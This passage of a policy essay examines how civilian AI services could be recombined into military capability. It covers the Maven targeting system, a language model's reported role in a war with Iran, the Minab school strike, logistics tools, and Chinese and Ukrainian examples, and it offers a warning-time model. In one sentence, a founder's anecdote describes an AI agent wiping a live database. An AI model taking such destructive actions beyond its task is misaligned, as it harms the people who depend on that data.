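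Services that share a model may differ only in their instructions, tools and data, so turning a hospital planner into a camp planner could begin with new written instructions. Li's experiments show how small the difference between services can be. Li rewrote three small teams of agents, for mathematics, programming and answering questions from several documents, each as a single model with a set of skills. Accuracy stayed within four percentage points of the original in every case, while the single model used 54% fewer tokens and took about half as long. The Agentic AI Foundation hosts a standard format for such skills, which its *Projects* page calls "an open format for reusable agent expertise".

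Li's method can merge a team of agents only if they use the same model, work in a sequence and share everything they know. It fails if the agents work against each other, as in a debate. Limits on data and access are therefore the boundaries between services most likely to last. For example, even a very capable freight model cannot plan an army's supplies without access to the army's stock records.

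Cost also keeps some AI services specialized. Tomašev and colleagues point out that large general models are expensive to run, so companies often prefer a smaller one that is good enough for a single job. A model shrunk to translate contracts may be useless for planning a military deployment. But the developer normally keeps the large model too, so this specialization limits a foreign buyer of the small model more than it limits the developer's home state.

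Foundation models may also make many services in an economy depend on the same few developers, because only a few companies can afford to train the best models. A fault in one model could then appear in all the services built on it, including those that check the others. A government that wanted to reassemble its civilian services for war might need the cooperation of only three or four companies, whereas it could have needed hundreds in the economy that Drexler described.

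## Military systems built from commercial AI, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026 the American armed forces connected commercial data software and commercial language models to their own intelligence feeds. They used the combined system to help choose targets in a war with Iran, and built logistics tools on top of it during the war. Ukraine and China provide smaller examples. Nearly all the builders were armed forces that already had weapons, secret data and experienced contractors, so these cases are better evidence of how quickly an army can adopt commercial AI than of how quickly a country could turn civilian services into an armed force.

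### The parts of the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main software for turning intelligence into targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which sells software for combining and analyzing data, then became the main contractor.

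*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, draws on the Pentagon's public demonstrations to describe how the system is used to find and attack a target. If an analyst is looking for a mobile missile launcher, for example, a drone sends video and a computer-vision model draws a yellow box around a likely launcher. The detection appears on a map that also shows friendly forces and reports from other sensors, and the analyst checks whether the model is right. The software then ranks the aircraft and missile units that could attack, using time, distance and fuel. An officer can order the strike and watch the result without changing programs.

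| Part | What it does | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Bring in drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and ship positions | Mostly the armed forces and intelligence agencies |
| Detection models | Find and label objects in images | Project Maven and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency |
| Object model and shared map | Tie together all the data about one thing and show it in one place | Palantir's commercial platform |
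| Language models | Search and summarize documents, look for patterns, suggest courses of action | General-purpose commercial models, at first Anthropic's Claude |
| Workflow tools | Carry a target from detection to a strike order | Palantir, for military users |

The object model, which Palantir calls the Ontology, is the least visible part and probably the most important for recomposition. As Vincent explains in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026), it connects datasets and models to the real things they describe, such as facilities and equipment. For example, if a ship appears in a satellite photograph, a radar track and a port's records, the object model links all three to that ship, so every program that looks up the ship's position gets the same answer. The relief agency in the hospital example needed a common record of this kind before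 its services could work together.

In 2024, Maven drew on 179 data sources at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen a good deal since. In March 2026, Palantir demonstrated that Maven could take in detections from an outside AI system and let users ask an AI agent about them in ordinary language. Adding another service to an existing platform like this may take fairly little work.

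The military was already using some of this commercial software years earlier. According to Lawfare's history of Project Maven, the Marine officer Drew Cukor helped bring Palantir's data platform to Afghanistan in 2011, where it gained 250 users in eight weeks. The platform combined reports from different sources, which revealed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times. Cukor later became Maven's founding director, and a colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model for an early demonstration. Maven runs on Palantir's Gotham platform, which police forces and private companies have also used, as Albergotti notes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

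Claude is a clearer case of recomposition, because Anthropic built it as a general-purpose model and most of its uses have nothing to do with war. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Less than sixteen months later, according to press reports, American forces were using it through Maven against Iran. Maven was about nine years old by then, and the Pentagon could add a language model in months only because it had already spent years connecting the data and training the detection models. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude, after a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms.

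### What Maven replaced

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that finding a target, planning an attack and ordering it had once taken "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand. In September he put the number at "six, eight, ten" (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The Command Post Computing Environment is one of the older programs whose tasks Maven automates, according to a U.S. Army article, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*.

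Under the older arrangement, some analysts had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor said that people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images its satellites took in a single day.

The best public measure of the improvement comes from exercises. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven with commercial companies through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. An assessment of the 2023 and 2024 exercises, quoted by CSIS, found that about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff.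 An exercise is easier than a war, and other things improved in the twenty years between the two groups, but these factors are unlikely to account for all of a hundredfold difference in staff.

Most of this gain probably came before Maven made much use of large language models, since Palantir did not announce its plan to bring Claude to classified networks until November 2024. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency estimated that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. The exercises suggest that joining the data and automating detection had already helped a great deal. This fits the experiments on teams of AI agents, in which adding agents helped little unless they brought different information.

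### How far Maven has spread

By March 2026 every American combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in each region or for each major function, was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, and he linked the increase to the war (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). But Palantir had earlier claimed that the number of users was doubling every six months, and at that pace 50,000 users in January would have become about 125,000 by late September. The war may therefore not have sped up Maven's adoption, though it may have made the system more important.

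The Marine Corps widened access to Maven again on October 1. Its administrative message describes Maven as a government-owned, contractor-operated commercial platform that holds Defense Department data and interfaces (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Pentagon had raised the limit on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Its 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management platform.

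These figures show that a large military can make commercial software central to its work within a few years, but not that it could do so cheaply or in secret. The US military had a decade of preparation, a willing contractor and the world's most expensive collection of sensors. Much of what makes Maven military is its data and its link to weapons, the first and last rows of the table of parts, which have the least civilian content.

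### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026, and American officials have said openly that Maven was part of it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports their public statements. At a Palantir conference on March 12, Stanley said that Maven combined intelligence into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to attack a target, and generated possible attack plans. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, had said the day before that AI tools were helping to sift "vast amounts of data in seconds", though he did not name Maven in that remark.

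The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. They included more than 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air defense targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Stanley later said Maven helped the armed forces reach that total. CSIS says Maven helped with more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven.

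It is much less clear how many of those targets AI found. The *Washington Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, which repeats the claim, notes that Maven is not on Central Command's published lists of the forces in the operation, though the lists mention capabilities that cannot be listed. Even if the *Post*'s sources are right, hundreds of suggested targets would be few compared with 13,000 strikes.

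Former military officials told Albergotti that Central Command had been compiling its list of fixed targets in Iran for decades, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. The number of strikes also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were within range, so the tenfold increase in targets struck can't all be attributed to software. Maven probably made the campaign faster, but nobody outside the government can say by how much.

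### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the number killed range from about 150 to 175, most of them children. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the records that American planners used had not been updated to show its conversion to a school. The accounts broadly agree on these facts but not on what part AI played.

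In March, officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who maintained the target list, and pointed out that an internet search could have revealed the school. In May, Klare described a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without enough human supervision, but still considered AI's role unclear.

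Later reports focused more on how people had used the software. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were reportedly built into the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets.

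On July 13, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the strike on an Iranian school (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In September, Bloomberg published an investigation citing officials involved in the unreleased review. Erfan's newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarizes the investigation. The newsletter's headline overstates the findings, which list overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts.

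Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry. Both accounts could be true. The outdated records are well established, but Maven's recommendation rests on one news organization's reporting, and the public evidence does not establish that AI caused the deaths.

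The old records matter most for recomposition because an army that joins eight or nine systems into one also combines their errors. An error that might once have stayed in a single database can then reach the officer who orders the strike, and the faster process may remove the time in which somebody would have noticed it. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, has also warned that human approval could become a formality if people rely on the machine's output. These flaws would do little to reassure a rival, since a system that acts quickly on bad information is still dangerous to the country it is aimed at, and perhaps more so.

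### Target options in seconds

The Pentagon's next step is Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, announced it in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The announcement lists the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners but not Central Command, so the Iran war is not evidence of how well Agent Network works.

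Agent Network is the closest public example of an orchestration layer for targeting. Its contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, a smaller company that supplies software for coordinating AI agents. The department describes the result as an interoperable network of agents, roughly what someone worried about recomposition would have predicted. It also states that the agents do not select or strike targets by themselves, and that commanders make every decision. "Within seconds" refers to preparing the options, not to choosing one or carrying it out.

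The announcement contains no test results, and people who know the technology disagree about what to expect. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model can perform only a limited number of operations per token, so it must sometimes make things up when a task needs more computation. This limits a model working alone, but it matters less for an agent that can pass a calculation to ordinary software, as an agent inside Maven presumably could.

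Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, told Defense One that agents had already done weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he also described a company whose agent wiped a live database. A Pentagon security official thought it would be nearly impossible to govern every agent that military offices are now building. Agent Network shows what the Pentagon wants to assemble and who it has hired, but it does not yet show that a network of agents produces better targets than Maven's existing tools.

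### Transportation Command's wartime applications

Moving goods has many more civilian counterparts than targeting does. U.S. Transportation Command, or Transcom, moves troops and cargo for all the American commands and takes sick and wounded soldiers to hospital. The systems it built during the Iran war are the closest available evidence on whether AI for logistics can be put together quickly.

When the war began, Transcom's leaders moved data scientists and engineers from a separate building onto the floor of its operations center, where they could see force movements and both sides' attacks as they happened. Officers brought them problems, and they tried to deliver a working first version of a tool within 24 hours, then improved it as the officers used it. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, told Vincent that the technologists produced about 33 applications in the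 first two weeks.

One of the tools collected State Department cables, picked out those that affected transport, and answered questions about them. Transcom's political adviser had been receiving hundreds of pages of these cables, some of which contained news that could stop an aircraft, such as a government closing its airspace or refusing the use of a base.

Another tool used the data on aircraft movements and cargo that Transcom had put into Maven. Each morning the commander, General Randall Reed, could ask what had happened in the last 24 hours and, in about 15 seconds, get a summary that included how many movements were late. Four or five people used to spend hours preparing the same report. These are the command's own figures, and they don't measure the accuracy of the summaries.

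Samuelson said that some of the prototypes were still in use in the autumn but did not say how many. If five were, the two weeks produced a few useful tools and many experiments, whereas twenty-five would mean that Transcom had rebuilt a good part of its reporting. The count of 33 is therefore good evidence that it has become easy to try an idea, but much weaker evidence of how much lasting capability the command gained.

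The 24-hour target also depended on earlier work. Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025) reported that Transcom had begun using Maven by the spring of 2025. Before anyone wrote the first wartime application, the command had the platform, permission to put secret data on it, and analysts who knew the transport network. Reed said in April 2026 that the command had spent the previous year and a half working out how to rewire its networks, according to DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026). A government that started with only its civilian freight companies' software would have to do that preparation first.

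The two tools described above report what is happening but don't decide which ship should carry which cargo. An enemy makes the most difference in that harder kind of planning. A commercial freight planner finds the cheapest reliable route and reuses it, which makes the trucks' locations easy to predict. Reed wants nearly the opposite. In DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026), he describes a move toward randomized deliveries and warns that enemies could manipulate algorithms to mislead supply planners. The fourth number in the invented example of the freight planner and the army camp represented this gap between commercial and military planning.

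Other parts of military logistics are less advanced than Transcom. *Data-Centric Command and Control*, a U.S. Army article, lists separate systems that track spare parts, equipment readiness, and personnel, and adds that "What is missing is the integration". It proposes connecting them to Maven so that planners could forecast each unit's needs from current data instead of standard tables. CSET, the Georgetown center that published Probasco's work, suggests in a study of possible uses for AI in military decisions that similar tools could speed up ammunition supply.

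Stanley made much the same admission in September. He said the armed forces were good at using AI for immediate tactical tasks but not at connecting their supply data all the way back to the factory, which they would need to do for a war of 90 or 180 days. Harper quotes him calling this a challenge his office is now working on.

The Pentagon integrated targeting, the most military of these tasks, years before logistics, which has the most civilian software to borrow from. This is nearly the reverse of the order the hospital example suggests. One reason is that Project Maven began with drone video, and money and attention stayed on targeting. Another is that supply chain data belongs to thousands of suppliers and offices. A good civilian counterpart makes a service easier to convert, but a military may still convert a different service first because it wants that one more.

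### GenAI.mil and the difference between access and integration

GenAI.mil is a website through which Pentagon personnel can use commercial chat models. The Pentagon announced it in December 2025 and planned to offer it to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on the site. Grok, from Elon Musk's AI business, and OpenAI's ChatGPT followed on August 31, 2026, as Vincent reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

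The three products are approved for sensitive but unclassified work. People use them for office tasks that civilians also do, such as drafting documents, planning and filling out travel forms. The military version of ChatGPT keeps the commercial features, including chat, shared files and custom assistants that can repeat a task.

About thirty times as many people have access to GenAI.mil as to Maven, but a rival that looked only at access would overestimate GenAI.mil's relative importance. A captain can use a chatbot on GenAI.mil to improve a supply memo, but the chatbot doesn't have the trucks' locations unless the captain types them in, and nobody can use it to send the trucks anywhere. Maven has live data, a common record that its programs share, and buttons that lead to orders. The models in the two systems may be of similar quality, so most of the difference lies in the data each system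 has and the actions people can take through it.

GenAI.mil and the military's classified systems could move closer together. CSIS reports that Google, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to provide models for classified networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon had already given Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop agents for national security work. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) quotes the official in charge at the time on putting commercial products into "an integrated capabilities approach". A soldier who learns to build an assistant on GenAI.mil could later use the same skill on a classified system.

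Even with those contracts, the Pentagon cannot move all its AI work to commercial services. Mazol said the department cannot use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data, and it has asked Congress for money to build its own. General models were the easiest part to obtain, since the Pentagon gave its staff products from three leading suppliers within about nine months, while Maven's data connections took years.

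### Ukraine and China

Ukraine built Delta, a digital battle map, on a smaller budget than the Pentagon's. Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group, started it several years before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Delta combines drone video, satellite images, sensor data and reports from people on the ground, and soldiers can open it on an ordinary laptop, tablet or phone. In February 2023 the Ukrainian government approved its wider use and allowed the military to host it on cloud servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles. Developers later added AI that recognizes vehicles in drone video.

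Delta shows that a country can combine many sources into one picture without Palantir or American wealth. Its builders relied heavily on commercial devices, internet connections and cloud computing, but they designed the map for war from the beginning and added AI later. Delta is therefore good evidence that commercial technology makes military software cheaper, but only weak evidence that somebody could recompose finished civilian AI services into the same thing. Thousands of soldiers also corrected it every day under fire, which no peacetime project could copy.

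China is the better test of what a rival can do with downloaded models. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt the models without asking permission. In 2024, researchers including some from China's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. They had adapted it from an early version of Llama, the American company Meta's open-weight model, by training it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny fraction of the data Meta had used to train the original.

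Chinese buyers have since turned to Chinese models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen a dozen People's Liberation Army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they estimated would take human planners 48 hours. The state-owned arms maker Norinco advertised a military vehicle that used DeepSeek.

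A tender shows only that a unit wanted to buy something, and a university's claim is weaker evidence still, so neither establishes that Chinese forces have a working equivalent of Maven. The tenders do confirm that recomposition is not limited to the United States and does not require the model developer's cooperation, since Meta's license for Llama prohibited military use. The defense news site C4ISRNet reported in July 2026 that Chinese military researchers had also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to help train defense systems.

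By downloading a model, these researchers got the same kind of component that Palantir obtained from Anthropic. The download did not provide weapons or an equivalent of Maven's 179 data feeds and decade of exercises. The People's Liberation Army may be able to supply these, since it has its own sensors and weapons. A country without sensors and weapons would be little closer to a system like Maven after downloading the same model.

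## What services lack as a military force, and how much warning the missing parts give

A government that combines its civilian AI services gets plans, schedules, designs and software. To fight a war, it also needs weapons and vehicles, data about its own forces and the enemy's, networks that keep working under attack, trained units, and the doctrine and legal authority to use them. If acquiring these takes years and outsiders can see it happening, a rival has time to respond and may feel able to wait.

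The missing parts hold back a rich country with a small army far more than they hold back the United States or China, which already have large forces and mostly need to connect new software to them.

### The missing parts

The times for weapons in this table come from real programs. The other times are rough judgments about a government that has good civilian AI but little experience using AI in its military.

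| Part | Time to supply it | What AI could shorten | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and vehicles | Weeks to modify a simple drone, 5 to 10 years for a typical Western program, about 20 for a stealth fighter | Design, software and simulated tests | Factories, orders for parts, test flights |
| Military data | Months to connect existing records, years to collect new ones | Sorting, labeling and translation | Radars, satellites and reconnaissance flights, but not databases |
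| Secure networks | A year or two to adapt existing ones, longer to build new ones | Writing code and finding flaws | Antennas and satellite launches, but not encryption |
| Trained units | Months for a crew, years for a large force | Lessons and simulated practice | Recruitment, bases and large exercises |
| Doctrine and legal authority | Years for doctrine, days for a change of rules | Drafting and war games | Published doctrine and laws, but not secret orders |

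Lead times for weapons vary the most. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), a U.S. Army War College article, puts a typical Western defense program at five to ten years from concept to deployment. Luke Pollard, a British defense minister, wants to cut procurement time from six years to two. But the engineers of Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and explodes, can change the design within weeks when soldiers report a problem.

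Modifying a drone already in production is much easier than creating a new weapon, so a country starting from nothing would need far longer than weeks. But a Lancet drone costs only $30,000 to $35,000, and its makers have used smuggled commercial Nvidia modules to help it find targets. A rival could have years of warning about a new stealth bomber but very little about a stock of cheap armed drones.

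Collecting data takes longer than connecting it to AI services. Gilli and Gilli point out in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that designers of modern weapons need to know the enemy's defenses, tactics and doctrine, as well as the conditions in which the weapon will operate. AI could sort recordings of foreign radar signals, but an aircraft, ship or satellite has to make the recordings first, and other countries can often see it doing so.

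Networks also depend on physical equipment. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli says that using drones in war takes a communications system that most countries lack. AI can help write and check the software, but an army still needs radios, cables and satellites that work while an enemy tries to jam or destroy them. Even the wartime applications that Transportation Command built in 24 hours ran on a platform it had spent much longer preparing.

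Training can matter when both sides have similar equipment. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, British ships hit with 2.45% of their shots and German ships with 2.3%. The German gunners started very well and got worse during the day, while the British improved, which Gilli and Gilli attribute to better drill, tactics and experience. Poor preparation can also make good technology dangerous. RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important* (2025) gives the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew made errors with a badly designed combat computer.

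AI tutors and simulators could shorten training, and robots could reduce the number of people who need it. Ruzic reports that Ukraine's defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, expects robots to eventually do all the fighting. But a large force would still have to practice together, and big exercises are hard to hide.

Doctrine takes years to develop and teach, and armed forces publish some of it. In 2023 and 2025 the Chinese military's newspaper printed articles by Wang Ronghui on "dissipative warfare", which aims to disorder an opponent's military, political and economic systems faster than the opponent can recover. Ruzic reads them as a plan to exploit the time that Western forces spend on human review. Foreign analysts can learn from such articles what the writer recommends, but not what Chinese units can do.

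Legal authority can change much faster than doctrine. Ukraine moves commercial technology into combat within weeks, partly because its government and people are fighting for the country's survival and accept risks they would probably refuse in peacetime. Ruzic doubts that other countries could reproduce these conditions without a similar war. A rival therefore can't count on peacetime rules to slow down a country that believes it is about to be attacked.

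### Cyber operations

Cyber operations need fewer of these parts than any other kind of attack. The attacker needs computers, skilled people or capable AI, knowledge of the target's network, a way in, and permission to attack. A country with a good network defense service already has much of this, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it.

AI may also improve faster in cybersecurity than elsewhere. OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) uses cybersecurity as its example of "spiky AI", which has extraordinary ability in a narrow area. It warns that an advance inside a small data center may be essentially impossible for outsiders to detect. A government can also test a cyber weapon on its own copy of the target's software, whereas a new fighter has to fly before anyone can rely on it.

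An attacker who wants to shut down only one port's cranes, rather than every computer in the city, usually still has to enter the network and study it for weeks or months beforehand. The defenders might catch the intruder during that time, but they would not necessarily learn how capable the attacker's AI was or how many other networks it had entered.

Cyber operations can do serious damage but cannot occupy territory. A government planning an invasion might use them to blind air defenses just before its aircraft arrive, but it would still need the aircraft. A rival that missed the cyber preparations could still be warned by the movement of ordinary forces. It would have no such warning of a cyberattack meant only to disrupt its economy.

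### Why assembly could stay slow

Gilli and Gilli make the best case that the missing parts will take a long time to assemble. They argue that advanced weapons have become so complex that copying them is harder than it was a century ago, even though designs and components now cross borders much more easily. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Going from 300 components to 300,000 raises the number of pairs that could conflict from 44,850 to about 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do. No shared format solves this problem for engine parts the way MCP helps with software.

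To use foreign knowledge, a country therefore needs laboratories, test sites, skilled workers and past experience, which economists call absorptive capacity. The Soviet Union, for example, obtained secret information about how the U.S. Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but its own milling machines were not precise enough to make them.

Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning people gain it through experience and cannot fully write it down. The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

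To test the argument, Gilli and Gilli compare two rising powers. Germany matched the British battleship *Dreadnought* within three to five years of its 1906 appearance, although Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and put the J-20 into service in 2017. By then Chinese hackers had taken about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for American stealth aircraft, and China had spent some $22 billion on engines for its combat aircraft. In early 2019, Gilli and Gilli still judged the J-20 inferior to the American F-22, which had entered service in 2005. China has had more than seven years since then to improve the J-20.

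Their history of civilian industry is even more relevant to recomposition. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce produced a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business and turned the chassis of a luxury car into an armored car. In the Second World War, American factories built heavy bombers with methods carmakers had used for Cadillacs. Today's commercial manufacturers would find it much harder to switch to military production, because they lack resources such as special radar ranges and test pilots with combat experience. They also rarely need the precision required for a stealth aircraft, which can become visible to radar if three screws stick out by less than an eighth of an inch.

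Richard Danzig, a former U.S. Secretary of the Navy, made a similar point about organizations in an interview with Pruet and colleagues. He said what armed forces gain from AI depends less on the technology than on "the assimilation process", and compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. An army may have excellent software and still lack officers who trust it, units that have practiced with it, and rules that let them use it.

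These arguments are weaker when a state reassembles AI services it built itself. It does not have to copy anyone, and the engineers with the tacit knowledge work in its own companies. Military AI also involves more than advanced aircraft. In 2019, before today's language models, Gilli and Gilli thought AI could complement human designers but not replace their creativity and intuition.

Mauro Gilli's view of drones has held up less well than the argument about fighters. He told Gady that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away" and that basic countermeasures greatly limited what drones could do. Ruzic reports that Britain alone delivered 10,000 drones to Ukraine in 2024 and 100,000 in 2025. Jamming is still a serious problem, as Gilli expected, but armies have responded by buying drones in huge numbers and giving some enough autonomy to finish an attack without a radio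 link. A country that cannot build an F-22 may therefore still be able to assemble a dangerous force with drones.

### Whether AI could speed up every stage

Drexler expects AI to remove many of these delays. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he predicts a large increase in "general implementation capacity", the ability to design, develop, deploy and adapt complex systems quickly and on a large scale. This covers manufacturing and robotics as well as software. A country might then change its whole force posture, meaning the kinds of forces it has and how it deploys them, in years instead of decades. Drexler thinks that in realistic scenarios this might take only months.

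The disagreement with Gilli and Gilli depends mostly on whether AI can speed up the slow physical stages, testing and production. Suppose a weapon takes ten years: four for design, three for testing, and three for building factories and producing the first units. If AI makes only design ten times faster, the program still takes 6.4 years, compared with one year if every stage is ten times faster. Gilli and Gilli show why testing and production have been slow, but their evidence comes from programs that had no help from advanced AI. Drexler describes what such AI could do, but only in a scenario, with no measured example.

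Pruet and colleagues give an example between these views. They imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, but the United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines. If AI greatly sped up research but not shipbuilding, a government might have excellent new designs long before it had the weapons.

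Computing power is one resource a government could redirect quickly. Pruet and colleagues propose a measure called Compute Mobilization Latency, the time from a decision to use computing for a national purpose until the capacity is ready. A country with few data centers but close ties between companies and the armed forces could mobilize computing power faster in a crisis than a country with many data centers that belong to different companies and don't connect easily to military systems.

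Pruet and colleagues give no figures for any country. Even a very short latency would shorten only one part of the lead time, because an army that took over a commercial data center in a week would still need its own data, networks and weapons. The takeover might also be easy to notice if customers suddenly lost service.

### Calculating the warning time

The missing parts reassure a rival only if it can discover the effort and respond before the new force is ready. Let T be the lead time, from the decision to assemble the force until it is usable, and let D be the delay before the rival detects the effort. The warning time W is what remains:

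W = T − D

The rival also needs some time, R, to respond by building defenses, moving forces or finding allies. The missing parts give it enough warning only if W is at least as large as R.

If a force takes 18 months to assemble and a rival notices after 6, the rival has 12 months of warning. If it needs 9 months to respond, it has 3 months to spare. If AI cuts the assembly time to 8 months and the response time to 4, but detection still takes 6, the rival has only 2 months of warning. It is then 2 months short, even though it can respond more than twice as fast as before.

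The rival loses here because its intelligence agencies did not speed up. It has enough warning only when D is no larger than T − R. If AI speeds up assembly and response equally, that limit shrinks in the same proportion:

| Speed of both sides compared with before | Lead time (T) | Response time (R) | Longest detection delay the rival can afford (T − R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 18 months | 9 months | 9 months |
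| 1.5 times as fast | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 times as fast | 9 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 3 times as fast | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |

If the rival takes 6 months to detect the effort, it has enough warning as long as both sides become no more than 1.5 times as fast. Beyond that, it has to detect the effort sooner or keep defenses ready so that it can respond faster.

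If the missing parts can be developed at the same time, the slowest one sets the lead time. Suppose new weapons take 18 months, a secure network 12, and training 10. Using AI to finish the network in 3 months would leave the lead time at 18 months. But if a great power already has the weapons and trained units, it lacks only the network, and its lead time falls from 12 months to 3. The same improvement in AI therefore matters much more when a great power makes it.

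Cyber operations can make the warning time, W, negative. If a government can prepare an attack in one month and its rival would take two to notice, W is −1 month, and the attack is ready a month before the rival knows about it. The rival has to rely on the defenses it already has.

Governments have to estimate all of these numbers, and the builder's plans can mislead them. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* explains why American programs tend to be too optimistic about new technology. People underestimate how long their work will take, and managers competing for money have a reason to exaggerate. If a program manager promises in 12 months what will take 18, a rival that believes the promise will calculate 6 months of warning instead of the actual 12, and will wrongly conclude that it cannot respond in time. The detection delay is even harder to estimate, because nobody can tell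 how long they have been missing something they haven't yet noticed.

Pruet and colleagues argue that a country is less likely to attack first if it believes it has time to respond to an AI-based disruption. An accurate estimate of warning time could therefore calm a rival, while a pessimistic one could frighten it needlessly. Pessimistic estimates about civil aviation needlessly frightened governments between the world wars.

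### The fear of converted airliners

Early airliners and bombers were both large aircraft that carried heavy loads over long distances, and many of the airliners were former bombers. In 1922 P.R.C. Groves, who had represented Britain on aviation questions at Geneva, began warning that an enemy could turn its airliners into bombers. He worried most about Germany. The Treaty of Versailles forbade it military aircraft, but its airlines dominated the routes of central Europe, and Groves suspected they were partly a front for a future air force. In 1928 German airliners flew more than three times as many miles as British ones.

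Airlines already owned the aircraft and employed the pilots, so people thought conversion would take days or even hours and give a rival almost no warning. Many also believed that no response would work. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then serving in the British government, told Parliament that "The bomber will always get through". Holman recounts in *World police for world peace* (2009) that Baldwin also spoke favorably in that speech, though without much hope, of abolishing all air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

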